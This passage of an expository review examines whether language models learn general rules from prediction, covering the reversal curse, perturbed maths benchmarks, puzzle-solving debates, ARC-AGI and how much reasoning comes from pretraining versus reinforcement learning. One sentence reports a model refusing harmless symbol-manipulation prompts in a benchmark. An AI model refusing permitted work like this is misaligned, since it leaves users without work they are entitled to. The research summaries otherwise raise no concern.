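Accuracy also fell when one inference depended on another. Suppose that going forward then right leads to the same place as going right then forward. If forward leads from 1 to 0, right leads from 0 to 2, and right leads from 1 to 3, then forward must lead from 3 to 2. If one of the first three steps is also unseen, the network has to infer it first. Networks trained on two-step paths correctly predicted 95% of the unseen steps that required one round of inference, 49% of those that required two, 15% of those that required three and 5% of those that required four. Training on four-step paths raised accuracy for two rounds to 95%, but accuracy on the longest inferences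 levelled off at about 20%.

Detkov and Thomson then fine-tuned pretrained language models, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, on facts about 512 renamed people. One version of the text named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left her out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Models trained on the first version got about 1% of unseen facts right. Models trained on the second got 45% right for predecessors and successors, and 73% for grandparents. The wording partly explains the grandparent result, because "Dana's parent's parent" comes close to giving the answer. When the researchers removed such hints from an artificial world with the same kind of rule, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%.

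Neither version taught the models to infer "Ines's child is Dana" from "Dana's parent is Ines". A parent can have several children, so the two relations are not exact opposites. In an artificial family tree, a 10% chance of a second child lowered accuracy from 99% to 63%.

### The reversal curse

The failure with parents and children was already well known. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Given the description, as in training, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time. When training put the name first and the test gave the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models and more paraphrases of the facts did not help.

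They found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these facts GPT-4's training data contained or in which order it stated them, and the company may have trained the model not to reveal personal information. But Meta's Llama base models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

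The reversal curse occurs because the loss on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A, but not for predicting A after B. More text helps only if it also states the fact in the other order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that many facts are so rare that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens. They got much better results on reversals by also training models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact.

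Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, confirmed that ordinary next-token training still fails to teach a model the reverse of a fact. In one test, they trained a small transformer on 40,000 short statements, leaving out the reverse of 200 facts. The training data included nearly every other fact in both directions, yet the model's accuracy on the missing statements was close to zero. Accuracy rose to 100% when the researchers instead hid words anywhere in a statement and trained the model to restore them. When they never hid the first name, so that the model never had to predict it, accuracy fell back to zero.

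Coda-Forno and colleagues think that even the successful networks stored a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, rather than storing the fact once and reading it in either direction. The internal activity for the two was far apart, and a linear probe could not reliably recognise them as a pair. They cannot exclude a more complicated link that a linear probe would miss.

Language models can nevertheless reverse a fact given in the prompt, and Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 does this well. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention can go from the description to the name as easily as from the name to the description, and ordinary text offers plenty of practice in referring back to earlier facts. But a fact learned in training exists only as a change in the parameters that makes one continuation more probable after a particular beginning. So a model may have learned a general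 procedure for reversing facts but apply it only to facts in the prompt. It can sometimes work around this with a chain of thought, writing out facts it can recall in the forward direction and then reasoning from that text.

Language models can also be inconsistent when they infer from a prompt. Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Newer models may do better.

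### Why a lower loss did not settle it

In each of these experiments, a network could reach a very low error through more than one mechanism, and the error alone did not determine which one it learned. Networks learned a good street map from random walks but not from shortest routes. Networks given planets' coordinates and a short context learned forces, while those given a long context learned ellipses. Hiding one number in a path made networks use a rule that they otherwise ignored. The data, their format and the task all influenced which mechanism a network learned.

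Scale was a poor substitute for these choices. Detkov and Thomson's larger networks failed as completely as their small ones, although all of them were tiny by current standards. In the taxi experiment, Beckmann and colleagues found that a much narrower network trained on random walks took illegal turns on 3.3% of routes, compared with 8.5% for the original network with 1.5 billion parameters. For orbits, the longer context reduced the error but made the forces harder to read.

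Human text is far more varied than any of these training sets. It states many facts in both directions, includes detours as well as shortest routes, and often leaves out intermediate steps, so a model may learn rules from it that it would not learn from a narrower collection. But this variety is uneven, so a language model can learn the rule for one kind of inference and only memorize answers for another, while its average loss combines its results on both.

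## Do models trained on human text reason as people do?

Researchers could compare the networks that played Othello or predicted orbits with rules they had chosen themselves. For claim (b), that prediction on human text also recovers the rules of human reasoning, they first have to decide what those rules are. The phrase can mean at least three things:

- norms, such as those of logic and arithmetic, which determine the correct conclusion whoever is reasoning
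- habits, the regular ways in which people actually think, mistakes included
- rule-finding, the ability to infer a new rule from a few examples

A model may have one of these without the others, and learning the norms can conflict with learning the habits. Suppose that seven in ten writers give the wrong answer to a logic puzzle. A predictor that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the wrong answer and 0.3 to the right one has an expected loss of 0.61 on the answer, while one that knows the logic and assigns 0.95 to the right answer has an expected loss of 2.11. Pretraining therefore rewards a base model for reproducing common mistakes, while post-training on correct answers discourages them, so it matters which kind of model researchers test.

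### Irrelevant details in school mathematics

Someone who has a correct method for a problem can use it whatever names and numbers the problem contains. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template. They filled every template with new names and numbers 50 times. In further tests they added two extra conditions to the questions, or a detail that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. The models wrote out their working, and these are the percentages they got right:

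| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (base) | 48.0 | 41.1 | 5.5 | 16.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B (post-trained) | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o (post-trained) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview (post-trained) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

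The strongest evidence is the effect of adding irrelevant details, which lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points, more than chance can explain. Changing the names and numbers made no difference to GPT-4o's average, and the drops for other models are open to dispute. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. But a score on 100 questions is uncertain by several points, and they accept that these drops would not be statistically significant under a test that other researchers prefer.

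Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. A more charitable explanation for the kiwi error is that nearly every stated detail matters in school problems, so a model might guess that the questioner wants the small kiwis left out. That would be a sensible guess, though the arithmetic would still be wrong. This explanation works less well for another question, which gave today's prices and mentioned that they had been 10% lower last year. Asked what the shopper should pay now, o1-preview reduced the prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not be confused by new names, but they did not give the questions to any children.

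### Probable answers and improbable ones

Thomas McCoy and colleagues traced such failures to pretraining in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They predicted that language models would be more accurate when the right answer is probable as text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant, such as decoding a simple cipher. If a cipher moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet, "dbu" stands for "cat" and "dub" for "cta", and the rule is equally easy to apply to both. Yet GPT-4, a post-trained model, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one.

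This behaviour is reasonable when a predictor's decoding is uncertain. Suppose the decoding favours an unusual sentence over a common one by nine to one, but the common sentence appears a hundred times as often in text. Combining the two gives odds of about eleven to one for the common sentence. This corrects misreadings in ordinary text, much as a person reads past a typing error, but in a cipher it replaces the right answer with a more familiar one.

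Post-training weakens the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the tests on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did considerably better than earlier models. But o1 was still more accurate, and wrote fewer tokens of reasoning, on probable examples and common tasks than on improbable examples and rare tasks.

### Newer models on altered questions

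*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four post-trained models using 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 school problems. A model counted as collapsed if its accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered questions. GPT-4o mini collapsed on versions with additional context, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled them well. The added sentences were on topic but not necessarily disguised as part of the calculation, so this does not show that Gemini would ignore a detail like the small kiwis. All four models collapsed when the prompt contained instructions that conflicted with the task. They also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating a number instead of pointing out the impossibility.

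None of these four models came out in 2026, but other researchers have run related tests on models from that year. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrites problems from a mathematics competition in 13 ways, for example by laying the text out in a snaking line. Among post-trained models, GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%. Claude's loss was mostly because it refused to process prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its result is weak evidence about its mathematical ability. Models also had more trouble reading text that snaked vertically than text that snaked horizontally. Gemini's score fell from 99% to 65%, and the open model Qwen3's fell from 16% to about 1%, although the mathematics was identical.

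Ordinary typing errors did more harm. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated keyboard slips lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode by 14.7 percentage points on average, more than for any other leading system in the comparison. The drop was largest in school mathematics. The same model copes better with snaking text, possibly because a reader can undo a systematic rearrangement exactly, whereas a slip can destroy information. People also find garbled questions harder, so this result is weaker evidence than the kiwi example that the model hasn't learned a rule.

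### Hundreds of moves without a mistake

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The rule is short. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, and move the n − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves follows from this:

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

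Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested post-trained reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 31 moves with five disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. On easy puzzles, models without a long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but as difficulty increased further, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the full solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped.

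*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a quick reply to the paper written largely by the model Claude Opus, showed that flaws in the experiment caused some of the failures. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a boat, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Lawsen also estimated that the list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 or 13 disks would exceed some models' limit of 64,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked for a short program instead of the full list of moves for 15 disks, the models usually wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

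Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible river crossings and the tallest towers. The collapse remained because it had begun on smaller puzzles, with seven or eight disks in the tower and three pairs at the river. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the output limit and suggests that the models ended their answers early. Stopping early cannot be the whole explanation, because Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

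DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would have needed only 99.3% accuracy on each move to do that. The same accuracy would solve 81% of five-disk puzzles and about 0.1% of ten-disk ones, so all-or-nothing scoring could produce a sudden collapse here, as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic. A short program makes no such slips, but people do, and most of them might well make one somewhere in 255 moves. Lawsen's programs show that the models can state the rule, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model may have recalled the program instead of working it out.

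A constant error rate does not explain all of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. River Crossing leaves more choices open at each step, but Shojaee and colleagues reply that such a short puzzle still has few possibilities. They suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, which would be another example of McCoy's probability effect.

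A later experiment, partly from the same company, tested whether models could execute a rule they didn't have to discover. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning strategy for Checkers Jumping, where n red and n blue pieces in a row have to change places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They asked for each move in a separate prompt and took a vote among repeated answers. GPT-5.2, post-trained and set to low reasoning effort, finished 96% of the puzzles with 16 pieces a side, which take 288 moves, but none with 15 a side, which take 255.

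The reason was a few positions in which the model was wrong more than half the time, so voting confirmed the mistake. Different models mostly went wrong in different positions, which means the positions were not hard in themselves. When Pushkin and Abbé had GPT-5.2 predict eight moves ahead and compared overlapping predictions, it finished every puzzle with 15 a side. The model could therefore find the right moves in those positions, but whether it did depended on how much of the sequence it wrote at once, even though the strategy does not depend on this.

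### Mistakes that people make too

People also depart from logic in regular ways. In the Wason selection task, a person sees four cards that show D, K, 3 and 7, and has to check the rule that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Only turning over the D and the 7 could reveal a violation, but many people choose the D and the 3, the two symbols that the rule mentions. They do much better when the logic is the same but the content is familiar, such as checking that everyone drinking beer is over 18. Psychologists call this a content effect. In a related effect, called belief bias, people tend to accept an argument whose conclusion they believe even when the conclusion does not follow, such as "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers".

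*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compares people with five language models, including Chinchilla and two base versions of Google's PaLM 2. In a pooled analysis of all the answers to the Wason task, the odds of choosing the correct cards rather than the two cards the rule mentions were about four times as high when the rule was realistic. The base models presumably learned this sensitivity to content from human writing.

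The models' wrong answers were less humanlike. In the same analysis, when the rules were arbitrary, people who answered quickly chose the K and the 3, the exact opposite of the right answer, about once for every 14 times they chose the two mentioned cards. The three base models chose the K and the 3 slightly more often than the two mentioned cards. Familiar content helps both people and models, but this is weak evidence that they get their answers in the same way.

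### Predicting people's choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments contained over 10 million choices, and the researchers rewrote every session as plain text, with the instructions, what the participant saw, and each choice. This extra training taught the model, called Centaur, to match what people did, whether or not they were right, so it is neither a plain base model nor an assistant.

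In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the models psychologists had built for particular experiments. It also did well on tasks that differed from its training. One task replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Another offered three options, where similar experiments in the training data had offered two. Centaur also predicted people's answers to logical reasoning questions, a kind of task missing from its training data, better than Llama did before the fine-tuning.

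Liu and Ding (2025) doubted that Centaur understood the tasks. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* they removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. A person given different instructions would choose differently, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It may have been relying on patterns in the choices themselves, such as people's tendency to repeat a choice that was just rewarded.

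Centaur's defenders have a fair answer to part of this. In experiments with many rounds, the text includes the participant's earlier choices, and if those plainly go against the instructions, a good predictor should ignore the instructions too. But the defenders then have to accept the more important point, that Centaur can predict choices without using the information that gave people their reasons. Its accuracy makes it a useful summary of how people behave in such experiments, but doesn't show that the network goes through the same steps as people, just as predicting orbits accurately didn't show that a network had learned gravity.

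Reading times link human habits to the pretraining loss more directly. People spend longer on unexpected words, and psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −ln(probability), the same quantity that a base model's loss averages. If lower loss made models more like people, surprisal from better models should match reading times more closely. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) found that in three families of base models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, the larger models predicted text better but their surprisal matched reading times less closely.

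One cause was that large models predict rare words, such as names, too well. Someone who has read billions of pages might expect a minor politician's surname after the first name, but an ordinary reader slows down at it. This counts against the idea that better prediction leads steadily towards human thinking. The best predictor of everyone's writing has to draw on far more knowledge than any one writer has, and it need not share the limits of memory and attention that shape how a person reads.

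### Finding a rule that nobody has stated

Following known rules and copying known habits could both come from examples in the training data. François Chollet, a researcher who had long criticised benchmarks for rewarding memory, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test something else. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is a much smaller invented example, with numbers for colours, 0 for an empty cell and strokes between rows:

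| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 2 0 0 / 2 0 0 / 2 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 0 / 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 3 0 / 0 3 0 |
| Test | 0 0 4 / 1 0 0 / 0 0 0 | ? |

From the first example, the rule could be to copy the top row into every row or to extend each coloured cell down to the bottom. The second example excludes copying, which would have produced an empty grid. The answer to the test is therefore 0 0 4 / 1 0 4 / 1 0 4. Real puzzles use larger grids and less obvious rules, and each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver cannot just look it up.

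On ARC-AGI-2, a harder second edition, scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0%, a figure OpenAI itself reported in September 2026. The low scores of 2025 did not reflect a permanent limit on language models.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the examples with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal from what happens. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game's state to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

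On the same day, the foundation measured a score of 99.9% for Astra with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what information the model has available during a long session. The model was the same in both tests, so the additional 37 points came from the software around it. The most likely explanation is that Astra can find the rules of nearly all the games but, with the standard harness, loses track of what it has already worked out. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the 0.50%, because both come from the same general-purpose harness. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

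This is the best evidence that recent systems can infer new rules, and it is much harder to explain by memory than a score on school mathematics. But all of these systems are post-trained, and outsiders do not know how many similar puzzles their developers had them practise on. Most people solve such games without this practice, which could teach a model the kinds of rules puzzle designers like, though not the answers to unpublished games.

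### Languages that nobody speaks

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) included a base model in a test with new rules. "Stochastic parrot" is a critical name for a language model that only recombines patterns from its training text. The researchers invented languages with features that are rare or unknown in real ones, and described these languages in the prompt without any example sentences. Unlike in ARC-AGI, the models did not have to infer the rules, but they could not get far by continuing familiar text. Only one of nineteen characteristic strings from the test appeared anywhere in eight large collections of training text, and only in unrelated contexts.

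One language consisted of letter pairs that are rare in English. Showing a model a list of such pairs might be enough to make it repeat them, so the researchers also gave models the list but asked for an ordinary English story. The table gives the typical (median) share of the listed pairs among all letter pairs in a model's output:

| Model | English story, no list | English story, list shown | Story in the new language |
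|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 with thinking (post-trained) | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o (post-trained) | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 70B (base) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The post-trained models responded clearly differently when told to use the letter pairs than when only shown them. Llama's stories in the new language did not differ reliably from those it wrote after only seeing the list.

Another test asked the models to put a second, irrelevant verb beside every main verb. When the researchers added that the second verb should be unrelated in meaning to the first, all the models, including Llama, chose less closely related verbs. This is the best sign in the study that a base model can act on the meaning of a new instruction.

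The hardest tests were translations between two invented languages. In one test, the ending "-qw" marks the past in the first language and the future in the second, so a model that copies the endings gets the tenses wrong. All the models came closer to the right translation than random strings did, but a model could achieve that by copying fragments of the prompt. In a second test, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 with thinking typically scored 0.65 out of 1 for similarity to that answer, while GPT-4o scored 0.06 and Llama scored zero. Qwen3 occasionally produced a perfect translation.

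Knowing which words usually follow which does not easily explain an exact translation under about fifteen new rules, so the study refutes the crudest version of the parrot argument. It also confirms McCoy's finding in a new setting. Whether the answer had to avoid ordinary English predicted failure better than anything else, including the number of rules. Most models did worse on a language with one main rule, to write in rare letter pairs, than on others with two or three rules that left the English words in place.

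Zimmerman and colleagues argue that their results count against the parrot argument even for base models, but Llama's results provide little support for this beyond the verbs. Its failures are also hard to interpret, because a base model given a description of an invented language may continue the description, or produce a forum thread about it, instead of writing a story. Llama might have been unable to apply the rules, or it might not have responded to the prompt as a request.

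## How much of today's reasoning comes from pretraining?

The systems that solved FrontierMath and the ARC-AGI-3 games had all gone through post-training, so their successes are evidence for self-supervised learning only to the extent that pretraining supplied the abilities and post-training brought them out. Researchers have tested this by giving base models more attempts, better sampling or small interventions, and measuring how much of the gain from post-training these fail to reproduce.

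### Rewarding answers that a program can check

The post-training behind reasoning models is mostly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code with tests. In a widely used version called GRPO, each round goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its own chain of thought.
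2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Gradient descent makes the tokens of answers with a positive A more probable and those of answers with a negative A less probable.

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Nobody shows the model how to reach the answer. Every token of a right answer gets the same credit, including those in any false starts.

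If all eight answers are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore gets no signal from the problems that most require new reasoning. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 0.8% chance of getting at least one of eight answers right. A network with random parameters and GPT-2's vocabulary would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so this training has to start from a model that already succeeds sometimes.

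### Many attempts at the same problem

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

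Take an invented test of two problems. The base model solves the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 60% and lowers the second to zero:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 20 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, first problem | 10% | 65% | 88% | 100% |
| Base model, second problem | 2% | 18% | 33% | 99% |
| Base model, average | 6% | 42% | 61% | nearly 100% |
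| Trained model, average | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is five times as good on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it somewhere between ten and twenty.

Yue and colleagues found that base models can overtake their versions trained with reinforcement learning when both get many attempts at each problem. They saw this in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during reinforcement learning, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. They concluded that the training makes a model find solutions more efficiently but does not give it new ones.

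A right answer may be a lucky guess, though. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, and for five of six clear cases in the AIME. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is correct too, and reports that the trained models then do better than the base models for every k.

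The crossing also appeared in programming, where luck doesn't explain code that passes all its tests. But Yue and colleagues started those experiments from models that had already had some post-training, so that result is weak evidence about pretraining. The hand-checked solutions are better evidence, although there are only about thirty. They show that base models can sometimes reason correctly through problems they usually fail. For someone who needs one answer and can't check it, the model's accuracy is still its single-attempt score.

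### Sampling and steering a base model

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to match the trained model's single-attempt score with a base model, without training it. They sampled whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. Suppose one possible answer begins with token *a* and has probability 0.40, while three others begin with token *b* and have probability 0.20 each. Ordinary sampling begins with *b* 60% of the time. Low-temperature sampling, which sharpens the choice of each token separately, raises this to 84%. The fourth power of the probability is 0.0256 for the answer that begins with *a* and 0.0016 for each of the others, so with their method 84% of sampled answers begin with *a*. The method favours openings that lead to one probable answer over those that lead to several less probable ones.

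Nobody can list all possible answers, so the sampler approximates this. It picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing probabilities. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the sampler raised a base model's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 78.5%. The sampler therefore recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but low-temperature sampling alone recovered 67%. On a programming test, the sampler beat the reinforcement learning model, whose reinforcement learning had covered only mathematics.

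The result does not carry over to harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on 120 AIME problems. On a single attempt, it solved 10.0% of them before reinforcement learning and 19.3% after. Karan and Du's sampler brought no consistent improvement. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that the sampler beats low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suits the task fairly well.

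Zhang and colleagues then gave both models the same unfinished answer and used the trained model's token only where the two models' first choices differed. The choices differed at about 4% of positions, and these substitutions recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. Other imitations failed, such as inserting "Wait" at fixed places to copy the trained model's tendency to stop and reconsider, which cut the score to 4.5%.

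These answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so four per cent means the trained model made about 250 choices in each. Where the models disagreed, the trained model's choice mattered more than the decision to stop sampling there. With the same opening, using the base model's own first choice at those positions gave only 14.7%. The experiment shows that the models differ at only a small share of positions, but it doesn't show that those differences are trivial.

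Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, worked on the networks' internal activity instead. They sorted reasoning models' sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each type they found a direction that makes a base model take that kind of step when added to its activity. They used the reasoning model to determine when to add one. For four models trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, this recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on three mathematics tests, by steering 5% to 12% of the tokens. For four distilled models, which developers train on the written reasoning of a stronger model, it recovered 11%.

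Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps that it can already take, while distillation teaches it new ones. Yue and colleagues' results agree on distillation, since their distilled model beat its base model no matter how many attempts each had. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, however, the reasoning model chose when to steer the base model, and the researchers had fitted the steering directions to the reasoning model's output, so part of its skill may have reached the base model that way. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a direction taken from a base model caused backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model itself, which suggests that a base model can contain a component of reasoning without using it to reason.

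### What reinforcement learning can add

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, including problems the base model failed on every attempt. But those failures can't prove that the base model couldn't solve them, because a model with a success rate of about 1% could still fail 256 times in a row.

But we shouldn't count every solution the base model could produce as an existing ability. If a solution needs ten choices that the base model makes with a probability of 5% each, the model produces all ten about once in ten trillion attempts, so in practice nobody would have seen the solution. Training that makes the combination common has added something, even if the base model could already make each choice.

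A model may be able to compute f(x) and g(x) but not f(g(x)). Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that, with reinforcement learning, models that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, but models that had seen only the separate parts made no progress. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems made by joining two ordinary ones. The model got 69.4% of three-part problems right, compared with 40.3% for a model trained on ordinary problems.

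Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in (5 + 7) × 3 = 36. After reinforcement learning, models solved games with more numbers than they had practised on, and used arrangements of brackets that were not in their training. They learned evenly balanced calculations before long nested ones, and stayed weak on some of the nested ones.

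The main counter-evidence is *OMEGA* (2025), in which models became good at two mathematical skills separately, often scoring over 69%, but mostly failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy on problems that needed an unfamiliar strategy stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) may explain the difference. It reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills, while practice on single skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. This fits how the rewards work, because a model gets credit for combining skills only if a training problem requires it and one of the model's attempts succeeds.

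### Chess with both stages under control

OpenAI's chart could not show whether a lower loss caused the later gains in ability. Shen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) by giving base models with different losses the same post-training. They used chess, where pretraining takes little compute and a program can check every move.

They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves of human games from the website Lichess. Next they trained them on written lines of analysis, which consisted entirely of moves, so that the models would consider several continuations before choosing one. Last came reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a completely correct solution and 0 for anything else. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the share of puzzles solved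 on one attempt roughly followed

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the compute for reinforcement learning and C₀ a fixed reference amount. The first term gives the score at the reference amount, which is higher when the loss is lower. The rank correlation between loss and score reached 0.99, and was stronger after a lot of reinforcement learning than after a little. The second term adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in C, and this number is larger for models that have seen more games.

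The formula also suggests how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little when it starts from a weak model. The best share for reinforcement learning grows with the budget, from about 20% when the best model size is 50 million parameters to about 28% when it is 680 million. These shares come from the fitted formula, which holds only until the scores start to level off. It is unknown whether they apply to models thousands of times larger.

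For the larger models, reinforcement learning hardly changed the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts (pass@16), and further pretraining often raised it more. This agrees with Yue and colleagues, but Shen and colleagues also tracked the probability of each move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move instead. These two effects partly cancel out, so pass@16 can stay flat even when previously unlikely correct moves have become likely.

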